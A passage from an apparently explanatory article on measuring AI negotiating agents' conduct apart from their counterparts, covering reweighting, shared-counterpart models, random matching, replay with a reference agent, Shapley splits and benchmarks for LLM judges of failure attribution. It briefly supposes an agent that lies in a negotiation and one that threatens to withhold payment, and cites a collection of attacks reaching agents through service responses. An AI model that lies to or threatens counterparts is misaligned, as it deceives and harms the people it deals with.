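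Project Deal seems to point the other way. Some participants had asked for aggressive haggling. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After the researchers adjusted for asking price, the gain shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers with aggressive agents paid $0.56 more, which was also not significant.

Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, and notes the tension with Imas, Lee and Misra. But the estimate for aggressive buyers has a p-value of 0.778, which implies a 95% range from paying about $3.30 less to paying $4.50 more. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus, so the experiment can't rule out that instructions matter as much as the model for buyers. Aggressiveness is also only one feature of a prompt. Imas, Lee and Misra studied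 prompts that could differ in any way, and some of those differences, such as how clearly an owner describes what they want, may matter more than aggressiveness.

A later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), varied both the model and the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. The researchers then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. Because the researchers set the instructions themselves, better-informed owners could not end up with better models.

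Owners still affected outcomes through the information their agents had about them. Participants ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings, based on the chat, agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to missing information about the participants rather than to how the agents traded. Scoring an agent on how much its owner likes the book it gets would therefore measure the chat as much as the trading.

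### Reweighting to a common partner mix

Most marketplaces offer no such experiment, so an evaluator has to correct the existing log for differences in counterparts. The simplest correction is to calculate each agent's deal rate with each type of counterpart, then average those rates using the same weights for every agent. With equal weights, A's rate goes from 82% to 70% (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50), B's goes from 58% to 70% by the same calculation, and C's goes from 67% to 77.5%.

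Reweighting makes the result less precise. If A has 100 negotiations, only 20 are with hard counterparts, and those 20 must count for half of the result. Each hard negotiation gets a weight of 2.5 and each easy one 0.625, which makes the reweighted average about as precise as one from 64 evenly weighted negotiations. If A had met no hard counterparts, reweighting could not be used to estimate how it would do with them.

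The counterpart types must be based on something other than the focal agent's own results. If an evaluator calls a counterpart "hard" whenever the agent failed to close a deal with it, every agent will have closed 100% of its easy negotiations and none of its hard ones. If the evaluator then weights the two types equally, every agent will score 50%. Safer labels use facts fixed in advance, such as the counterpart's industry and budget, or its record with other agents. Even good labels correct only for the differences they describe, so some bias remains if A's easy counterparts are easier than B's.

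### Comparing agents through shared counterparts

When the same counterparts appear many times, an evaluator can drop the types and fit the social relations model without its relationship effects:

$$y_{ijt} = m + a_i + p_j + e_{ijt}$$

Here $t$ numbers the meetings between agent $i$ and counterpart $j$. Labour economists use the same equation for wages, with workers in place of agents and employers in place of counterparts. They separate the worker's effect on wages from the firm's by following people who change jobs. In a marketplace, counterparts that deal with more than one agent serve the same purpose as those job changers.

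For example, suppose agent L has dealt with counterparts S and T, and agent M has dealt with T and U, at these deal rates:

| Deal rate (invented) | With S | With T | With U | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 90% | 60% | – | 75% |
| M | – | 50% | 70% | 60% |

Both agents have met T, and L did 10 points better with it. If the agents differ by 10 points, S is 30 points easier than T and U is 20 points easier. The plain averages differ by 15 points because L's other partner, S, was easier than M's, U. The equation also predicts results for pairs that have never met, such as 80% for L with U.

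Without T, the evaluator could not compare L and M. If L had dealt only with S, and M only with U, adding 10 points to L's effect and subtracting 10 from S's would leave every predicted score the same. The evaluator could not tell from the data whether L was the better agent or S the easier counterpart. Before comparing any two agents, the evaluator therefore has to check that a chain of shared counterparts connects them. Agents that serve different regions or trade different goods often have no such chain.

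A chain can also exist but include too few meetings for a precise comparison. If L and M each met T only ten times, the standard error of the difference between them is about 22 points, even if L has met S a thousand times. Chance errors in such data also push the estimates of agent and partner effects in opposite directions. If L was lucky with T and closed 70% instead of 60%, L looks 20 points better than M instead of 10, and its usual partner S looks only 20 points easier than T instead of 30.

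Across a marketplace, such errors exaggerate the differences between agents and make strong agents appear to deal with difficult counterparts. Economists call this limited mobility bias in wage studies, where few workers may move between two firms. One remedy is to estimate how much chance adds to the variances and subtract it, as Kenny's correction does for a round robin. Another is to group counterparts with similar records and estimate one effect per group, which gives each link many more meetings.

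These corrections allow for agents choosing easy counterparts, but they assume that agents don't choose counterparts that suit them in particular. Suppose agent N would close 80% of its deals with suppliers of standard parts and 60% with suppliers of custom parts, while the average agent would close 70% with both. If N deals only with suppliers of standard parts, the equation gives it an effect of +10 percentage points, but N would be average for a firm that buys both kinds of part equally. This error can't be detected from the log because N never dealt with suppliers of custom parts.

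The price regression in Project Deal has a constant for each item rather than for each counterpart. Each item had one owner, so its constant also absorbs everything fixed about the seller's side, such as the lowest price the owner would take. No term in the regression absorbs differences between buyers.

### Matching some partners at random

A platform can avoid most of these assumptions by assigning partners at random in a small share of meetings. If it randomly splits 5% of 10,000 requests between two agents, the standard error of the difference in their deal rates is about 3.9 percentage points when those rates are around 75%. The difference is a conduct effect because both agents get the same mix of the platform's ordinary customers.

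Agents may still refuse the partners the platform sends, so the evaluator has to count every assignment, including those an agent turned down. Otherwise an agent could improve its score by declining difficult partners, and the mix of partners would again differ between agents.

The randomly assigned meetings also show how much an agent gains from its usual mix of partners. If it closes 82% of its usual meetings and 70% of the random ones, its usual partners account for the 12-point difference. Some of that difference may come from how the agent searches for partners and some from its listing position. Randomising the listing position as well, while still letting the agent choose its partners, would separate the two.

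Random matching still leaves agents competing for the same goods, so it can't show what would happen if everybody switched to the better agent. To measure that, the evaluator has to assign one agent to some whole markets and the other agent to the rest, then compare market totals. The sample size is then the number of markets, which is why 782 deals in four markets gave so little evidence on whether Opus created deals or took them from other agents. Real platforms rarely have many separate markets, but simulated ones are easy to repeat. If two all-Opus markets typically differ by about 46 deals, the standard deviation of one market's total is about 33, and reliably detecting a true difference of 27 deals would take roughly 23 markets of each kind.

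## Assigning responsibility within a single interaction

Suppose a buying agent A and a selling agent B agreed on a price, B delivered late, A threatened to withhold payment, and each rejected the other's settlement offer. The platform hosting them has to decide how much each agent contributed to the dispute.

Average effects don't establish who was responsible in a particular interaction, even when they come from randomly assigned meetings. If B started 80% of its past disputes, B is the better guess for this one too, but the other party started the remaining 20%, and this dispute could be like those. The particular pairing or chance, such as an unlucky delay, may also have contributed.

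### Replaying the dispute with one party replaced

An evaluator of AI agents can often replace one participant with another agent and rerun the dispute. This requires a *reference agent*, chosen in advance as the standard of comparison.

1. Restore the state at a chosen moment. This includes the messages so far, each party's private instructions and price limit, and the contents of any tools they used, such as the delivery log.
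2. Run A and B from that point many times. The real negotiation ended in a dispute once, but the same situation might produce one in 60% of runs or in 5%.
3. Replace A with the reference agent, give it A's instructions and limit, and run the negotiation as many times again.
4. Put A back, replace B in the same way, and repeat.
5. Replace both, and compare the four dispute rates.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that does this kind of rerun for a single agent's work. At any step, the tool can resample the agent's decision, force a particular action, change what a tool returned, edit the history, or swap the model from that step onward. Replacing a party amounts to swapping the model on one side of a conversation.

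The restore point determines what the replay can find. If the evaluator restores the opening of the negotiation, the replacement takes over all of A's conduct. If the evaluator restores message 9, anything provocative that A wrote earlier stays in the history, and the replacement has to deal with it. Replaying from several points can therefore show when the dispute became hard to avoid:

| Restored just before (invented) | A and B | Reference and B | Drop from replacing A |
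|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Message 5 | 65% | 30% | 35 points |
| Message 9, A's threat to withhold payment | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| Message 11 | 97% | 95% | 2 points |

Replacing A at message 5 helps a great deal, but that doesn't show that message 5 was a mistake, because the replacement also writes message 9. Shah describes the same difficulty and places the cause at the latest step where the effect is still distinguishable from zero. Here that is message 9, after which even a much calmer buyer could rarely have prevented the dispute.

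### Dividing the rise between two agents

Replaying the invented dispute from the opening gives these four rates:

| Dispute rate (invented) | Seller is the reference | Seller is B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer is the reference | 5% | 20% |
| Buyer is A | 15% | 60% |

The rate is 55 points higher when A and B meet than when two reference agents meet. Replacing one reference agent with A adds 10 points, and replacing one with B adds 15, so the remaining 30 points arise only when A and B meet. This is the *interaction*, 60 − 15 − 20 + 5 = 30.

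The interaction makes simple counts misleading. Replacing A lowers the rate by 40 points, from 60% to 20%, and replacing B lowers it by 45, to 15%. These drops add up to 85 points, more than the whole rise, because each includes the full interaction. Adding the agents one at a time to a pair of reference agents gives gains of 10 and 15 points, which add up to only 25 because neither includes the interaction.

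The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, averages each party's added effect over both orders of entry. If A enters first, it raises the rate from 5% to 15%. If it enters after B, it raises the rate from 20% to 60%. Doing the same for B gives

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(15 - 5) + (60 - 20)\big] = 25, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(20 - 5) + (60 - 15)\big] = 30$$

The two shares sum to the 55-point rise. Each is the agent's solo effect plus half of the interaction.

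Shah uses the same calculation to divide a failure among the steps of one agent's run. In a test case where the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, and the correct total was 0.91. Effects measured one step at a time added up to more than that total, as the 85 points do here. So far, Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with known causes.

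Replaying the interaction with 200 runs per pairing would not establish that B contributed more than A. The gap between their shares always equals the gap between the two mixed pairings, here 20 − 15 = 5 points, and with 200 runs per pairing its standard error is about 3.8 points. With 800 runs per pairing, the standard error falls to 1.9 points.

### How far to trust the split

The shares depend heavily on the reference agent. Suppose the evaluator had used a combative one that often starts quarrels itself:

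| Pairing (invented) | Calm reference | Combative reference |
|---|---|---|
| Two reference agents | 5% | 30% |
| A with the reference | 15% | 55% |
| The reference with B | 20% | 35% |
| A with B | 60% | 60% |
| A's share | 25 points | 25 points |
| B's share | 30 points | 5 points |

B goes from the larger contributor to a minor one, although neither B nor the dispute has changed. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, since B is much more quarrelsome than a calm seller and hardly more quarrelsome than a combative one. The evaluator should choose the reference before seeing any results, and preferably also report results for a second reference. A scripted counterpart would make a transparent reference, but the one Zhang and colleagues built for TERMS-Bench cannot handle a late delivery.

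Splitting the interaction effect equally is a convention. The Shapley value is the only division that adds up to the total, gives nothing to a party that never changes the outcome, treats interchangeable parties alike, and, when two games are added together, gives each party the sum of its shares in the two. Two agents are interchangeable with respect to an effect that needs them both, so each gets half. Dividing the 30 points in proportion to the solo effects instead would give A a total of 22 points and B a total of 33, and no replay could show that this was wrong.

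The size of the interaction effect, like that of a relationship effect, depends on the scale. Adding the two solo effects in log-odds predicts a dispute rate of 46% for A with B, which leaves only 14 of the 30 points unexplained.

A replay may also fail to reproduce the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then continued from them with a fixed program instead of a language model. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing the copies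 with each other would not have exposed the error, nor would comparing final scores, which were identical throughout.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no published replay method that reports how often its restored runs match the originals. For estimating dispute rates, restored negotiations need only end in disputes as often as uninterrupted ones. Checking this takes more than one dispute. The evaluator can save states during a few hundred test negotiations, let them finish, and compare their dispute rate with that of runs restored from the same states. Shah notes that models on a company's servers can give different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness, whereas a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed replays exactly.

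Getting access to B is often the bigger obstacle. If B belongs to another firm, A's owner has neither B's model nor its private instructions, and can only compare how A and the reference agent perform against a reference seller. That comparison measures A's solo effect of 10 points but not the interaction effect, which is the largest part of this dispute. A platform that hosts both agents can run all four pairings with simulated payments.

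Finally, causal contribution and fault need to be judged separately. Suppose B never delivered the goods, and the reference buyer pays regardless. Replacing A with the reference buyer would prevent the dispute, so A would get a large share for refusing to pay for goods it never received. Conversely, an agent that lies in a negotiation that was going to fail anyway contributes nothing to the failure but has still lied. Fault has to be judged against a standard of conduct, such as the contract, the platform's rules or the owner's instructions, and the evidence for a breach is in the transcript and the delivery records.

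### Counterfactual baselines in multi-agent learning

Replay has a relative in reinforcement learning, where several agents trained together receive one common reward and the trainer has to work out which of them earned it. A method from 2018 called *counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients* (COMA) compares the action an agent took with the alternatives it might have taken, while holding the other agents' actions fixed. Its measure of agent $i$'s contribution is

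$$D_i = Q(u_i, u_{-i}) - \sum_{u'} \pi_i(u')\,Q(u', u_{-i})$$

$u_i$ is the action $i$ took, $u_{-i}$ is what the others did, $\pi_i(u')$ is the probability that $i$ would choose action $u'$, and $Q$ is the expected reward, which a separate network learns to estimate. The sum is the *counterfactual baseline*, the expected reward if $i$ had acted as it usually does.

The same formula works with the chance of a dispute in place of the reward. Suppose that after B's late delivery, a threat from A leads to a dispute 70% of the time, a question does so 30% of the time, and a request for a discount 20% of the time (invented values). If A threatens half the time, asks a question 30% of the time and requests a discount 20% of the time, the baseline chance of a dispute is 35 + 9 + 4 = 48%. The threat therefore added 22 percentage points.

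If A always threatens, the baseline becomes 70%, and the threat adds nothing. The measure compares an agent with its own habits, which makes sense for training, where the goal is to find which actions the agent should choose more often. But if used to assign responsibility, it would let the most consistent offender escape blame. Shah's basic test, which draws a decision again from the same model, has the same problem, so a replay meant to assign responsibility needs an outside reference agent.

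Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe OASE's paired evaluation as the same principle applied to whole strategies, with simulated games in place of a learned estimate. Replay with substituted parties is closer to OASE in that it also runs the alternative instead of estimating it.

### Reading the transcript instead

Someone with only a transcript can look for the first hostile act, much as an evaluator codes threats and breaches by party. In the invented dispute, that is A's threat at message 9. This method takes little effort, and it is enough if the platform's rule is simply that agents must not make threats. It is weak evidence about causes, because the transcript doesn't show whether the reference buyer would also have made a threat after B's late delivery, or whether B would have refused to settle even without the threat.

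Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue more generally that a label from a finished transcript can't separate a cause of failure from something that accompanies it. In a collection of attacks on AI agents they examined, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a service's response. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the figure reflects the make-up of the collection.

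Many developers now ask a language model to read the transcript and name the responsible agent and step. The usual target is the *decisive step*, the earliest one at which correcting a single action would have turned failure into success. Who&When (2025), an early benchmark for this task, contains failed runs in which several agents worked together. Shah gives about 14% as the best accuracy at finding the step, while Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, quote 25.5% and 8.8% for the benchmark's two parts.

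Later tests show how much the result depends on where the failures came from. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs that its creators made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting an error, so the cause is known. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a method to rank steps by their wording and compared it with simple rules and with Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model without special training:

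| What to find | Random choice | Always the first step | Qwen2.5-14B | RecordRoute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, injected errors | 41.0% | 57.0% | 58.5% | 85.1% |
| Step, injected errors | 31.1% | 34.8% | 62.3% | 88.5% |
| Step, natural failures (TraceElephant) | 8.7% | 5.5% | 23.9% | 27.1% |
| Step, natural failures (Who&When) | 11.9% | 15.9% | 18.3% | 37.5% |

Qwen was barely better at naming the responsible agent than always choosing whoever acted first. RecordRoute did far better, but its accuracy at finding the responsible step fell from 88.5% on injected errors to 27.1% and 37.5% on natural ones, perhaps because injected errors carry recognisable wording that natural ones lack. When Duan and colleagues held out one agent framework at a time and tested on its injected errors, RecordRoute found 49.0% of the responsible steps overall, compared with 49.4% for always choosing the last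 step.

Stronger models help only somewhat. The best method scored in *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the step responsible in 45.2% of the 126 natural failures from Who&When. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six leading models from earlier in 2026 as judges. The two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, found the exact step in 17.9% and 19.1% of software engineering failures, and accuracy fell as runs grew longer.

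High attribution scores can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data, because the labels usually sat at the end of the run. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of their 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. In most of the others the agent had stopped before finishing, so no single action had made success impossible. The same may be true of a dispute in which both sides keep refusing to settle. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly scores judges against several human perspectives on each failure instead of a single answer.

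A judge can also score well by blaming every agent. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that on Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents in a conversation were at fault, this strategy tied GPT-4.1 on one common measure. It trailed GPT-4.1 by 19 points when the answer had to match the exact set of faulty agents. For a dispute between two agents, an evaluator should therefore check how often a judge blames both.

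A judge's accuracy may depend on the counterpart. Naagarajan and Streif tried to tell failed runs from successful ones by measuring how far each run's text differed from that of successful runs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a local open model did. If judges of negotiations behave similarly, a judge that works well on A's disputes with one seller could fail on its disputes with another.

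These benchmarks mostly involve agents that share a task with a checkable result. Negotiating agents have opposed interests, and a given step often has no single correct action, so the published figures are only a rough guide to accuracy on disputes.

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, nevertheless prefer using a model as a judge over replay. In their system, AgentLocate, one model reasons about what a corrected step would have changed, without rerunning the interaction, and other models check its answer. They object that changing one step alters all the later prompts and actions, which makes conclusions from replay unstable. This is a strong objection to a single rerun, but over several hundred runs the instability becomes part of the dispute rate, which the evaluator can measure with a margin of error.

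An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by using a judge to choose which messages to replay from. Replaying a 40-message dispute from every message, with four pairings and 200 runs per pairing, would take 32,000 runs. RecordRoute's three highest-ranked steps included the labelled step in 77.8% of the Who&When failures. If a judge could do as well on disputes, an evaluator could restore the negotiation just before each of the judge's three highest-ranked messages and run the four pairings from there, which would take 2,400 runs.
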